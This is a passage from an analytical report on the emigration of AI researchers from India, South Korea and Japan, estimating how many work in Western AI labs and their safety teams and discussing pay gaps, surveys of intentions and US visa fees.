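The Bank's figures imply a retention rate of about 84%, but this is probably too high for researchers. The sample covers only people who have had a job in South Korea since 2010, so a KAIST graduate who went straight to a US doctorate and then to a Western lab wouldn't appear in it. On the other hand, the sample may include some foreigners who worked in Seoul for a few years and then left.

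South Korea had a net outflow of AI workers in every year from 2010 to 2024 except 2020, when the pandemic closed borders. If all 11,000 AI workers abroad had left during those 15 years, the average net loss would be about 730 a year, well above the 190 or so that LinkedIn's rate implies for a workforce of 57,000. But 730 is an upper limit, because some of the 11,000 were already abroad in 2010, and others may have left as ordinary software engineers and learned AI skills later.

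The Chamber of Commerce's report gives a much larger figure, a "brain balance" for professionals in all fields, which worsened from a deficit of 78,000 in 2019 to one of 84,000 in 2021. The deficit is the number of Korean professionals who go abroad minus the number of foreign professionals who come to South Korea. As described, it doesn't count Koreans who come home, so an engineer who spends two years at a Samsung plant in Texas would add to the deficit by leaving but not reduce it by returning. This makes the brain balance a poor measure of brain drain, and an especially poor one of brain circulation.

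### The top scorers in India's engineering entrance exam

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for India, but a study of exam candidates shows how emigration varies with ability. In 2010, nearly 450,000 people sat the IIT entrance exam for fewer than 10,000 places. Choudhury, Ganguli and Gaulé (2023), in *Top Talent, Elite Colleges, and Migration*, followed the 1,000 highest scorers.

They found that 36% of the top 1,000 had migrated abroad, rising to 62% of the top 100. According to Quartz's *A third of India's IIT graduates leave the country*, nine of the top ten had left. Because these groups overlap, it is clearer to compare them separately: 53 of the 90 people ranked 11th to 100th had left (59%), compared with 298 of the 900 ranked below them (33%). The top ten is too small a group to support an exact percentage, but the difference between the top 100 and the rest is too large to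 be chance.

Choudhury and colleagues avoided the gaps in author lists and profile databases by starting with a complete list of top scorers from before anyone had left. This let them count people who went abroad as students and people who never wrote a paper.

The study also found that students at the five original IITs were 5 percentage points more likely to emigrate for graduate school than equally talented students at other institutions. This effect is small next to an emigration rate of 36%. Most of these students would probably have been just as likely to leave if they had gone to a different Indian college.

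The study's one-third figure covers only the top 1,000 candidates, who were about 0.2% of all candidates and around a tenth of those who won a place. Headlines about the study have exaggerated this finding. Quartz applies it to IIT graduates in general, and Free Malaysia Today's *A third of India's engineering grads go overseas for work* (2023) extends it to all engineering graduates. Emigration falls steeply with rank even within the top 1,000, so the rate for ordinary engineering graduates is probably much lower.

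The study isn't about AI, and many of the 1,000 will have gone into other fields. It also follows a single group of candidates, some of whom may have returned since. Still, it helps explain how India's net loss can be only 0.4% a year in Zeki's data when most of its very best students leave. Many go abroad for graduate school before they have done any AI research or held a job in India, so Zeki may never record them as leaving.

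### Why South Korea can retain most of its researchers and still lose some every year

South Korea's repeated net outflows are consistent with its 77% retention rate among NeurIPS authors, because a small yearly loss has little effect on a large stock. The Bank of Korea's numbers illustrate this. Suppose South Korea starts with 57,000 AI workers at home and 11,000 abroad, and has a net loss of 200 a year, which is about the rate in both Zeki's and LinkedIn's data. After ten years with no new entrants, 55,000 of the 68,000 would still be at home, and the retention rate would have fallen from 84% to 81%. Now suppose that 20,000 new people enter the field during the decade and nine in ten of them work in South Korea. Despite the net outflow every year, the AI workforce at home would have grown by 16,000 to 73,000, or 83% of the total of 88,000.

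A net loss of 730 a year would have a larger effect. Retention would fall to about 77% with the same number of new entrants, though the workforce at home would still grow by more than 10,000. (It is a coincidence that this matches the figure for conference authors.)

Arrivals also offset most of the departures, leaving a small net loss. The Chamber of Commerce reports that 2.85% of scientists and academics in all fields left South Korea and 2.64% came in, or about 93 arrivals for every 100 departures.

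South Korea retains 77% of its conference authors and 84% of the AI workers in the Bank's data. Part of the difference arises because the Bank's sample leaves out people who emigrated before their first job, but selection by ability probably matters as well. The share of South Koreans abroad is about 10% for workers in other fields, 16% for AI workers and 23% for NeurIPS authors. The definitions differ, but the share rises with specialisation, which resembles the pattern among India's exam candidates. Safety teams at Western labs recruit mostly from the most specialised group, so the share abroad among South Koreans who could do that work is probably closer to the conference figure than to the Bank's, and it may be higher than both.

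## How many work in Western labs and their safety teams

Nobody has published a count of staff at the leading AI labs by country of origin. Indirect evidence suggests that the labs' research and engineering staff include 800 to 2,700 people of Indian origin, 200 to 800 of Korean origin and at most a couple of hundred of Japanese origin. Safety teams are far smaller. A reasonable guess is that they include about 80 Indians, 25 Koreans and two or three Japanese, but the true figures could be several times higher or lower.

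### Contributor lists

Labs often credit the people who worked on a new model, and outsiders can look up where those people studied. The Economist did this for 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. It gave no share for India, South Korea or Japan.

The 15% counts anyone with a Chinese degree, so it only approximates the share of contributors who come from China. It would include someone from Seoul with a first degree from Korea and a master's from Beijing. The 483 contributors also include marketing, design and leadership staff, who are probably less likely than researchers to have studied in China. If a third of the contributors weren't researchers and nobody in that third had a Chinese degree, the share among the researchers would be about 22%.

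The Chinese share allows a rough guess at the Indian, South Korean and Japanese shares. Among the US doctoral graduates whom Fry and Glennon followed, 360 had a first degree from China, 143 from India, 50 from South Korea and 4 from Japan. If GPT-5's contributors came from these four countries in the same ratios, about 6% of all contributors would be Indian, 2% Korean and 0.2% Japanese, or 29 Indians, ten Koreans and perhaps one Japanese person.

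Another source suggests a smaller share of Indians. *Voices of Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked at leading AI researchers in the United States as of 2022. It found 50 from China, 14 from India, ten from Britain and nine from Taiwan. These were the top four, so South Korea can't have had more than nine. If GPT-5's contributors had the same ratio of Indians to Chinese, about 20 of them, or 4%, would be Indian.

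The other well-known list is a spreadsheet of 44 people in Meta's superintelligence team, which appeared on X in July 2025. The person who posted it attributed it to an anonymous Meta employee, according to Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*. The post described half the team as from China and 75% as first-generation immigrants. NDTV's *List Of 44 People In Meta's Superintelligence Team Revealed* counted two people of Indian origin, or 4.5%.

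"Indian origin" could refer to birth, ancestry or education. NDTV describes one of the two as a graduate of IIT Kanpur, so that person would probably also count under the first-degree rule. There is no published Korean or Japanese figure, but the percentages imply that both are small. Three-quarters of 44 is 33 immigrants, and subtracting 22 Chinese and two Indians leaves nine from all other countries combined.

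The group is so small that one more Indian hire would have raised the share from 4.5% to 6.8%. It also wasn't a random sample of Meta's elite AI hires, since Meta picked the 44 for a particular project and recruited many from the same few competitors. Even if it had been random, the result would be compatible with an Indian share of anything from about 1% to 15%.

The list can still correct vaguer descriptions. Fry and Glennon write that the first 11 scientists Meta hired for the lab were all immigrants, "mostly from India and China". If those 11 were still on the team when the list leaked, at most two of them were Indian.

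Later coverage has mostly repeated the Chinese figures. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a Washington Post essay, cites the 15% and the 50% as evidence of how much American AI depends on Chinese researchers. It also relays a claim from social media that at least half of the young Asian researchers next to OpenAI's chief executive in an April livestream were ethnically Chinese, but judging ethnicity from faces in a video is even less reliable than judging it from surnames.

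### Where new hires took their first degree

Fry and Glennon offer better evidence because they recorded where people took their first degree and where they went to work. Google hired 127 of the graduates in their sample, Facebook 66, Microsoft 55 and Amazon 40. About 47% of these 288 people had first degrees from low- and middle-income Asian countries, nearly all from China or India, and another 21% from other foreign countries, including South Korea and Japan.

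Indians made up 27% of the first group in the whole sample, and Koreans 13% of the second. If each nationality was as likely as the rest of its group to join these four companies, about 13% of the hires were Indian, 2.6% Korean and 0.2% Japanese. The same calculation for all 22 companies that Fry and Glennon class as top AI employers gives about 12% Indian and 3% Korean.

The absolute numbers are small, at about 73 Indians and 19 Koreans over five graduating years, or roughly 15 and 4 a year, from twenty leading US universities. These figures do not include people with doctorates from elsewhere or with no doctorate.

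The main weakness of the 13% estimate is its assumption that Indians and Chinese were equally likely to join these companies. If Chinese graduates were keener on Google and Indian graduates on university posts or start-ups, the estimate is too high.

The graduates in the sample also finished between 2014 and 2018, and the labs have changed a lot since. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki, the data firm whose migration figures appear in the AI Index. Since 2022, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% a year at Anthropic. At those rates, about half of OpenAI's technical staff and 60% of Anthropic's have been there for less than a year, even if nobody has left.

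More recent figures are available for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, though they cover researchers at all kinds of American institutions, not just labs. The Economist found that about 35% of the authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree and about as many had an American one, which leaves about 30% for everyone else. In Fry and Glennon's sample, Indians made up 26% of the graduates whose first degree was neither American nor Chinese, Koreans 9% and Japanese 0.7%. If the same proportions apply to the remaining 30% at NeurIPS, about 8% of all authors at American institutions were Indian, 3% Korean and 0.2% Japanese.

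The Carnegie data on the same conference suggest that these figures are about right. Roughly 330 Indian-trained and 134 Korean-trained authors in the sample seem to work abroad. If all of them worked in the United States, they would make up 9.4% and 3.8% of the authors there, but some must be in Britain, Canada or Singapore, so the true shares are lower.

Only the Meta figure in the table is a published count. The other estimates combine a published total with proportions from Fry and Glennon or, for the lower GPT-5 figure, from CSET.

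| Group | India | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jobs at top AI employers, doctoral graduates of 2014–18 | 12–13% | about 3% | 0.2% |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors at US institutions | 8% | 3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 contributors, including non-researchers | 4–6% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Leaked list of Meta's superintelligence team | 4.5% | – | – |

The Indian share is lower in the more recent groups. This could be a real decline, since India's share of NeurIPS authors has also fallen. But the groups differ in too many other ways to be sure, and the GPT-5 figure would be higher if it covered only researchers. The Korean share is more stable, at 2% to 3%.

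All of these figures probably miss some senior Indians. Among the professors who supervised the doctoral students in Fry and Glennon's sample, 91 had a first degree from India and 95 had one from China, even though the students included two and a half times as many Chinese as Indians. Nine had first degrees from South Korea and seven from Japan. If labs have a similar pattern, Indians will make up a larger share of senior managers than of the researchers who report to them.

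The sample included more Japanese professors than Japanese students. This fits with a generation of Japanese researchers having gone to the United States decades ago and few having followed them. It also means that a Japanese researcher in a Western lab probably did not take the US doctoral route that many Indians and Koreans take.

### What visa records can and can't show

US immigration records name employers and sometimes give a worker's citizenship or country of birth. To sponsor a foreign worker for a green card, a company usually must first apply for a labour certification, known as PERM. MyVisaJobs publishes the number of these applications by employer and citizenship.

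| Employer | Indian citizens | South Korean citizens | Chinese citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,287 | 83 | 2,130 |
| Microsoft | 1,470 | 21 | 444 |
| Facebook | 871 | 10 | 857 |
| Apple | 754 | 6 | 232 |
| Nvidia | 238 | 6 | 74 |

The figures are undated. They probably come from around fiscal year 2022, because MyVisaJobs lists Facebook and Meta Platforms as separate employers and the company changed its name in October 2021. Applications under the Meta name add 172 Indians, 123 Chinese and at most five Koreans.

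Google filed visa applications for about 15 Indians for every Korean, and Microsoft for 70. The doctoral graduates in Fry and Glennon's sample included fewer than three Indians for every Korean. The ratios probably differ because the visa figures cover all kinds of jobs. FrogHire, another site that compiles these records, lists 52,634 Google filings for software engineers and only 928 for research scientists. Many Indians go to the United States as software engineers, while Koreans seem to be much better represented in research than in ordinary software work.

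National visa totals are even less suitable for estimating who works in a lab. The US Department of Labor's *PERM Selected Statistics FY2021 Q1* shows that 49.1% of applications were for Indians, 12.7% for Chinese citizens and 3.4% for South Koreans. Indians outnumber Chinese citizens by nearly four to one in these totals, but at Google the Chinese outnumber the Indians by about five to three. The Korean total doesn't mainly reflect technology jobs. After Google, the employer with the most applications for Koreans was Case Farms, a poultry company, which offered an average salary of about $29,000.

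The same problem affects data on the H-1B, the main US temporary work visa for graduates. The Hoover Institution's *Who wins the H-1B lottery?* analysed 363,024 approved petitions from the lotteries for fiscal years 2021 to 2024 and found that 67% were for people born in India and 15% for people born in China. OpenAI made 239 filings for H-1B jobs in fiscal 2026, according to FrogHire, but the 67% is almost no help in estimating how many were for Indians, because it also covers outsourcing companies, banks and accountants.

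The newest labs have almost no green-card records. Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC PERM & Green Card Filings* (2026) found no labour certification applications from Anthropic. FrogHire lists eight for OpenAI, with Greece and Singapore as the leading countries of citizenship. Google has 13,711 applications on record but filed only three in fiscal 2026, so its citizenship data mostly describe people who applied years ago. Leading researchers can also apply for green cards in categories that don't require a labour certification.

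Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026) reports that Anthropic's certified H-1B applications rose from 10 to 59 between the second quarters of fiscal 2025 and 2026, while OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63. These applications to the Department of Labor describe a job and don't record the nationality of the person who will fill it. They often don't show whether the job is in research, either. More than half of OpenAI's filings, for example, are for a "member of technical" staff, a title that can cover both researchers and engineers.

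One dataset, Bloomberg's *2024-h1b-immigration-data*, could support a proper count of the Indians, Koreans and Japanese at each lab. It contains the registrations, selections and petitions from the 2021 to 2024 H-1B lotteries, including employers and countries of birth, which Bloomberg obtained by suing the US government. Nobody seems to have published such a count. It would still miss everyone who joined after 2024, and anyone who already had a green card, US citizenship or a different visa.

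Britain's regular immigration statistics give work visas by nationality, and the government separately lists the employers that may sponsor workers. Neither source links nationality to employer, so this method doesn't work for Google DeepMind's staff in London.

### An estimate for whole labs

Nolan gives the best headcount. Zeki tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, based on public information from August 2026. The total includes research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and members of technical staff. It excludes managers, executives, interns and people in non-technical or customer-facing jobs. Zeki doesn't give their countries of origin, so we have to estimate those from the shares in the previous table.

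For India, a cautious low estimate is 4%, which is India's share of NeurIPS authors worldwide and close to its share on the Meta list. The high estimate, based on the hiring of doctoral graduates, is 13%. The best single guess is probably 8%, the estimate for recent conference authors at American institutions.

For South Korea, the low figure is 1%, roughly the result of taking the highest Indian share and assuming that labs employ one Korean for every 15 Indians, the ratio in Google's green-card applications. The high figure is 4%, slightly above the share that would result if every Korean-trained NeurIPS author abroad worked in the United States. The middle figure is 2.5%.

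The Japanese share is based on four people in a sample of 1,757, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.6%. A high estimate of 1% allows for this uncertainty and for people who join a lab with a doctorate from Japan, whom Fry and Glennon's sample doesn't cover.

| Origin | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 840 (4%) | 1,700 (8%) | 2,700 (13%) |
| South Korea | 210 (1%) | 520 (2.5%) | 840 (4%) |
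| Japan | 20 (0.1%) | 40 (0.2%) | 210 (1%) |

Some estimates of India's share are much higher. IANS's *16 pc of world's AI talent is of Indian origin* (2026) reports a figure from a white paper launched at the India AI Impact Summit. Applying that 16% to the ten companies would give more than 3,300 people. But "AI talent" is usually a much wider category than research staff, and India's share tends to be largest in the widest categories, which is why it is so much higher in Zeki's pool than in the conference sample.

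The estimate also assumes that all 20,900 people work in the United States or Britain, but some don't. DeepMind opened a research lab in Singapore in November 2025, for example, and an IIT graduate at an American company's office in Bengaluru hasn't left India. Nolan doesn't list all ten companies, so a few may not be American or British. These problems inflate the figures, although Zeki's reliance on public profiles has the opposite effect.

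South Korea may be losing a larger share of its talent to these companies than India is, though it is losing fewer people. The middle estimate of 520 Koreans equals about 9% of the AI contributors Zeki found living in South Korea. The figure for India is about 3%, based on 1,700 people. Zeki probably misses many contributors in South Korea, which would exaggerate the difference, but the difference would disappear only if Zeki missed more than half of them.

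### How many people work on safety

No lab or research group seems to have published the origins of a safety team's members, so even the headcount has to come from estimates of the field as a whole. The usual source is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It starts from a list of known safety organisations and estimates how many people work at each. The total is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy. (Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one full-time equivalent.)

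Only the 600 technical researchers fit the definition of a safety team. The non-technical group has grown faster, from 100 to 500 in three years. Using the combined total of 1,100 would therefore nearly double the count of technical safety researchers.

The figure of 600 is probably too low. The post's author acknowledged in a comment that the search had missed some organisations. *Safety Research & Resources* points to a bigger gap in the list, which covers 68 organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. It may therefore omit researchers who make models more reliable in a lab's general research division or a university computer science department.

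*Safety Research & Resources* also cites an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks once researchers at big labs and universities are included. The estimate is vague and may well include people in policy. If it means 3,000 people and all of them worked at Zeki's ten companies, they would be 14% of the research and engineering staff there, and the narrower count of 600 would be about 3%. But both totals include many people at universities, non-profits and government institutes, so the labs' safety teams must be a smaller share of that staff than either percentage.

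The number has also grown since 2025. At the pace of the previous three years, 600 would be about 750 now. Allowing for some missing organisations and researchers, 1,000 is a plausible middle figure.

### An estimate for safety teams

The estimates below multiply these headcounts by the origin shares for whole labs. The low column uses 600 people and the lowest share, the middle column 1,000 people and the middle share, and the high column 3,000 people and the highest share.

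| Origin | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 24 | 80 | 390 |
| South Korea | 6 | 25 | 120 |
| Japan | 0 or 1 | 2 | 30 |

The high estimate is 16 times the low one for India and 20 times for South Korea. The extremes of each range are unlikely, because they require the headcount and the share to be wrong in the same direction.

The estimates for India and South Korea depend more on the total headcount than on the share from each country. If the Indian share is 8%, raising the headcount from 600 to 3,000 raises the estimate from 48 to 240 people. If the headcount is 1,000, raising the share from 4% to 13% raises the estimate only from 40 to 130. The corresponding ranges for South Korea are 15 to 75 and 10 to 40. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from disagreement about what counts as safety research, rather than about migration. For Japan the share matters more, because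 the high estimate of the share is ten times the low one.

The calculation also assumes that every safety researcher works in the United States or Britain. If a quarter of them work elsewhere, all the figures should be a quarter lower. That would change them much less than the choice between 600 and 3,000 does.

The least certain assumption is that safety teams have the same mix of origins as labs in general, and there is no direct evidence for it. Many people enter safety research without a doctorate, through short fellowships mainly in the San Francisco area and London. Indian professors at American universities, who help Indian students get into doctoral programmes, have less influence over this route. But a talented engineer in Bengaluru who has never published a paper may find it easier to get a fellowship than a place in a doctoral programme.

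The field probably also favours people who grew up in the United States or Britain. Much of the early interest in AI safety came from English-language online forums and student groups at a few American and British universities. Some jobs at government safety institutes require a security clearance, which recent immigrants find harder to get. If Indians and Koreans were only half as common in safety teams as in labs generally, the middle estimates would fall to 40 Indians and about 12 Koreans.

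Even the high estimates are small compared with the numbers usually cited in arguments about brain drain. The Bank of Korea counted about 11,000 Korean AI workers abroad, and 25 safety researchers would be about one in 440 of them. A policy that brought home a random 1% of those workers, or 110 people, would probably bring back no safety researchers. South Korea would do better to approach the few dozen safety researchers it wants.

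A small total also makes individual moves matter more. If 25 Koreans work on Western safety teams and five go home, a fifth of the group has returned, and those five could make up a whole research group in Seoul. The change would still be too small to show up in national migration statistics.

Replacing these guesses with a real count wouldn't be very hard. Someone could list safety researchers from team pages, papers and model reports, choose 300 at random, and look up their first degrees on public CVs. If 8% were Indian, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. At a share of 2.5%, the sample would include only seven or eight Koreans, enough to distinguish that share from 10% but not from 4%. It would probably include one Japanese researcher or none, so measuring Japan's share would require checking everyone on a complete list.

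## Why researchers leave, stay or return: surveys, pay, visas and return schemes

Korean newspapers often report that seven in ten of the country's young scientists are considering a move abroad, but far fewer go. Those who want to leave mostly give pay and research conditions as their reasons, and visa rules affect whether they can. The Indian and South Korean governments offer money to researchers who come home, but they have said much more about the offers than about how many people accept them.

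### Considering a move and making one

For a study published in November 2025, the Bank of Korea surveyed more than 2,700 science and engineering professionals in South Korea and abroad, according to The Asia Business Daily's *42.9% "Considering Overseas Employment Within 3 Years"*. Of those working in South Korea, 42.9% were considering a job abroad within the next three years, but only 5.9% had concrete plans. Among those in their 20s and 30s, 70% were considering it.

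Press reports on the survey give the three-year period but not the exact question. The wording matters because someone who once looked up salaries in California could honestly say they were "considering" a move. Later coverage has made the result sound stronger. *Korean researchers seek opportunities overseas despite record funding* (Korea Times, 2026) describes seven in ten as "actively considering" a move. In October 2026, the Segye Ilbo, a daily newspaper, put the share at over 70% for people in their 20s with a master's degree or doctorate. If that is the right group, the share for people in their 30s is probably lower. The survey also covered all of science and engineering, so AI researchers may well have answered differently.

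The Korea Research Institute for Vocational Education and Training analysed a larger survey, which asked 70,167 new PhDs who graduated between 2018 and 2025 about their plans. Yoon (2026), in *Nearly 1 in 5 Korean science Ph.D.s plan to leave Korea*, reports that 17.7% of the natural scientists and 11.5% of the engineers who graduated in 2025 intended to go abroad. Both shares were the highest of the period, up from lows of 13.1% for scientists in 2022 and 7.3% for engineers in 2021. The figure for engineers is probably the better guide to AI, since Korean statistics usually count computer science as engineering.

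Most of these graduates planned to go abroad temporarily. In every year, at least 79.7% of those leaving intended to do postdoctoral research, a temporary job that often leads to a professorship at home. The share who wanted an ordinary job abroad nearly doubled, from 6.1% in 2018 to 12% in 2025. If that 12% applied to engineers, about 1.4% of all new engineering PhDs would be leaving for such a job. The real share is probably somewhat higher, because natural scientists are especially likely to leave for postdocs, which lowers the average.

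Data on actual moves suggest that few people who consider leaving do so within three years. *"They Might All Be Lost Abroad"... With Only a 6% Salary Premium*, an Asia Business Daily article on the Bank's study of AI workers, reports that 1.4% of the South Korean AI workers who changed jobs in 2024 moved abroad, compared with 0.8% of other job changers. Even if every AI worker changed jobs once a year, only about 4% would leave over three years, a tenth of the share who said they were considering it. If a quarter changed jobs each year, about 1% would leave.

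This comparison is rough because the survey covered scientists and engineers of all kinds, while the job data cover anyone with an AI skill and miss those who leave to study. Measuring the gap properly would require asking a group of researchers about their intentions and checking three years later where they worked. No such study seems to exist for South Korea or India.

*Without Securing Talent, Korea Has No Future*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, cites the departure of 56 Seoul National University professors over four years as a "new brain drain". That is an average of 14 a year from a university with more than 2,000 professors. The losses could still badly hurt individual departments, especially if several of the 56 worked in the same field.

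India has no equally prominent survey, and the evidence on Indians' intentions is mostly anecdotal. In a 360info opinion article, for example, three researchers at O.P. Jindal Global University write that most top Indian scholars abroad fear being "lost in hierarchy" if they return, but they cite no survey for this. They also say that an exodus of Indian scientists from the United States has begun, without giving the number of returnees.

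### What would persuade people to stay

Surveys of intention are more useful for finding out why people want to leave than for predicting how many will. Pay was the main reason in the Bank of Korea's survey. Respondents also mentioned the research environment and professional networks (61.1%) and career opportunities (48.8%).

The Bank then estimated how much difference each factor made using a logit model, which relates the probability of a yes-or-no answer to several factors at once. According to The Asia Business Daily's *70% of STEM Workers in Their 20s and 30s Considering Overseas Jobs*, people satisfied with their income were 4.0 percentage points less likely to want to leave than people who rated it average. The difference was 5.4 points for job security and 3.6 points for promotion prospects.

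These effects are small compared with the 42.9% who were considering a move. If South Korea made all three improvements for everyone, and the effects added up, about 30% would still be considering it. The estimates may also be too high, because someone who has already decided to leave may judge everything about their current job more harshly.

Researchers' priorities vary with their degree and field. Job security and children's education mattered most to those with doctorates, while promotion and the research environment mattered most to those with master's degrees. Research conditions and children's education had more influence in biology and information technology, while job security mattered most in other fields. A pay rise alone would therefore probably persuade few AI researchers to stay.

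Employees of South Korea's government-funded research institutes put much more weight on pay. In an internal survey of 1,244 of them, reported by The Korea Times, 87.5% said low pay discourages people from joining and 83.4% said it drives people to leave. Respondents could choose several answers, however, so few would have left out low pay. When the Bank made its respondents prioritize what would most help Korean science, more chose a better research environment (39.4%) than higher pay (28.8%).

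Some senior researchers leave because of retirement rules at home. Korean universities have traditionally made professors retire at 65, so those over 60 find it hard to take on doctoral students. Choi Jun, one of the economists behind the Bank's survey, argues that these professors have little choice but to accept a good foreign offer. Seoul National University and the science university POSTECH have responded by raising the limit to 70. This may be one of the cheaper ways to keep supervisors, since the university has already hired them.

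Keeping people in the country doesn't necessarily keep them in research. The Korea Times describes a reunion of ten people who had started mechanical engineering together at Seoul National University. Only five were still on an engineering track, and the others had gone into medicine, law or big companies, or had settled in the United States. A student who switches from AI to medicine doesn't appear in migration statistics, but is as much a loss to Korean AI research as one who moves abroad.

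### Pay and the AI wage premium

The table compares research salaries in India, South Korea and the United States. The Korean and American figures come from The Korea Times and are converted at its rate of about 1,540 won to the dollar. The Indian figure is the annual payment under the government's new return scheme, reported in NDTV's *Government invites applications for Prime Minister Research Chair PMRC Scheme 2026* and converted at an assumed 90 rupees to the dollar.

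| Job | Yearly pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher with a doctorate at a Korean government-funded institute, average | 77.4 million won | about $50,000 |
| New graduate at Samsung, average | 55 million won | about $36,000 |
| Fellow under India's return scheme | 1.5–6 million rupees | about $17,000–67,000 |
| New researcher with a doctorate at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory | – | $120,000 |
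| New doctorate in Silicon Valley, one student's estimate | 300–500 million won | about $195,000–325,000 |

The Silicon Valley estimate comes from one Korean doctoral student at MIT, not a pay survey. The student said that salaries usually start at 300 million won and could reach 500 million in fields like AI. Even the lower figure is nearly four times the average for Korean institute researchers with doctorates, who may have been working for decades. The Bank found that scientists and engineers in general earned only about twice as much abroad, so the student's estimate implies a much larger gap for someone who could join an AI lab.

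Inflation has made Korean institute salaries less competitive. They rose by between 0.8% and 2.6% a year from 2020 to 2024, or about 9% in total. Prices rose by about 3% a year, so real pay fell by roughly 6%.

Some popular comparisons exaggerate the gap. The Asia Business Daily's *Graduate Student Numbers Hit Record High* has a headline contrasting a stipend of 1.5 million won with earning 500 million in the United States. The stipend is a junior researcher's monthly pay, while the 500 million is a yearly industry salary, more than a doctoral student in Illinois earns.

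AI skills also add little to workers' pay in South Korea. The Bank estimates that workers with these skills earned about 6% more than other workers in 2024. The premium was about 25% in the United States, 18% in Canada and 15% in Britain, France and Australia. According to the Korea Times, the Bank attributes South Korea's small premium to rigid wage scales and employers' limited use of performance pay.

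A low premium for AI skills may affect who leaves more than low wages do. Suppose an ordinary engineer earns 100 in South Korea and 200 in the United States. With the Bank's premiums of 6% and 25%, an AI engineer earns 106 in South Korea and 250 in the United States. Moving doubles the ordinary engineer's pay but multiplies the AI engineer's by almost 2.4. If all South Korean salaries doubled, the ordinary engineer would gain nothing by moving, but the AI engineer, now earning 212, could still earn 18% more in the United States.

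The general wage gap gives all workers a reason to leave, and the low premium for AI skills gives AI workers another. This could help explain why South Korean AI workers are more likely than other workers to be abroad. A higher premium would also encourage more people to learn AI skills, but it wouldn't close the general wage gap, which is the larger part of the difference in pay. If the Korean premium rose to 25%, the AI engineer in the example could still double their pay by moving.

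The 6% figure warrants caution. LinkedIn profiles rarely list salaries, so the Bank's comparison presumably relies on estimated pay. In a survey of employers, small and medium-sized Korean companies said they were paying a premium of 13.8% and would be willing to pay 18.2%. The averages also cover anyone with AI skills, most of whom could not get a job at OpenAI.

The premium does not predict emigration very well across countries either. Canada's premium is three times South Korea's, yet in Zeki's data Canada loses a net 0.27% of its AI contributors a year, not far below South Korea's 0.35%. This may be because Canada borders the United States, so its workers can move there more easily than Koreans can.

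(The Asia Business Daily's article also credits AI workers with a 27-percentage-point higher probability of working abroad. This can't be a simple difference between the two groups, because only 16% of AI workers are abroad at all. A probability 27% higher, with other characteristics held constant, would make more sense.)

### US and British visa rules

Most foreign graduates who want to stay and work in the United States need an H-1B visa. The programme offers 65,000 visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, and each lasts three to six years (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). When applications exceed these limits, the government holds a lottery. Universities are exempt from the limits, so a researcher with offers from a university and an AI lab would face the lottery only for the lab job. The most accomplished researchers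 can avoid the lottery with an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability.

In September 2025, President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which had typically cost employers between $2,000 and $5,000. Few employers have paid the fee, and it affected the usual route into a lab less than its size suggests, because it didn't apply to people already in the United States on student visas. A lab would owe the fee for a KAIST graduate still living in Daejeon, but not for one who had just finished a doctorate in Illinois.

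The courts have since blocked the fee. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged it, because it was a tax Congress had never authorised. In July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. The government then said it would not collect the fee while the ruling stood, according to Adams and Reese's *Yet Another $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee Update* (2026).

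The courts haven't settled whether the $100,000 H-1B fee is lawful. In another case, a judge found that the president did have the authority to impose it, and that decision is also under appeal (Littler, *Appellate Court Pauses $100,000 H-1B Fee Policy*). Trump renewed the order on 18 September 2026 (White House, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, 2026), even though a court had blocked the fee (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026). The renewal runs until 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). The law firm Fredrikson doesn't expect the appeals court to make a final decision in the states' case until some time in 2027.

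A separate proposal could affect many more AI researchers. In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limits. The fee would apply to people who switch from a student visa without leaving the country (Cardman, *$103,265 Fee Planned for All Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions*, 2026), so the KAIST graduate in Illinois would no longer be exempt. Universities would remain exempt (Brown University, *DHS Proposed Rule*, 2026).

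A leading lab could probably afford the fee, which is between a third and a little over half of the annual Silicon Valley salaries in the table. Small start-ups would find it much harder to pay. Some non-profit safety organisations might avoid it, because non-profit research organisations can qualify for the same exemption as universities.

The proposed fee might even help the labs. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that it would reduce demand so much that some of the 85,000 visas could go unused, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103K fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026). No lottery would then be needed, and any lab willing to pay could be confident of getting a visa. Well-paid lab researchers already have an advantage in the lottery, because a new rule gives applicants better odds if their wages are high for their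 occupation and area. The government proposed the rule in September 2025, as the law firm Fragomen describes, and it took effect in February 2026, in time for that spring's lottery.

Indians also face long waits for a green card, which gives permanent residence in the US. US law normally limits people born in any one country to 7% of the employment-based green cards issued each year. India has the same limit as much smaller countries but far more applicants, so Indians in the main categories for skilled workers have waited more than a decade. Koreans rarely face a comparable wait. The limit depends on birthplace, so someone born in Chennai stays in the Indian queue even after becoming a Canadian citizen.

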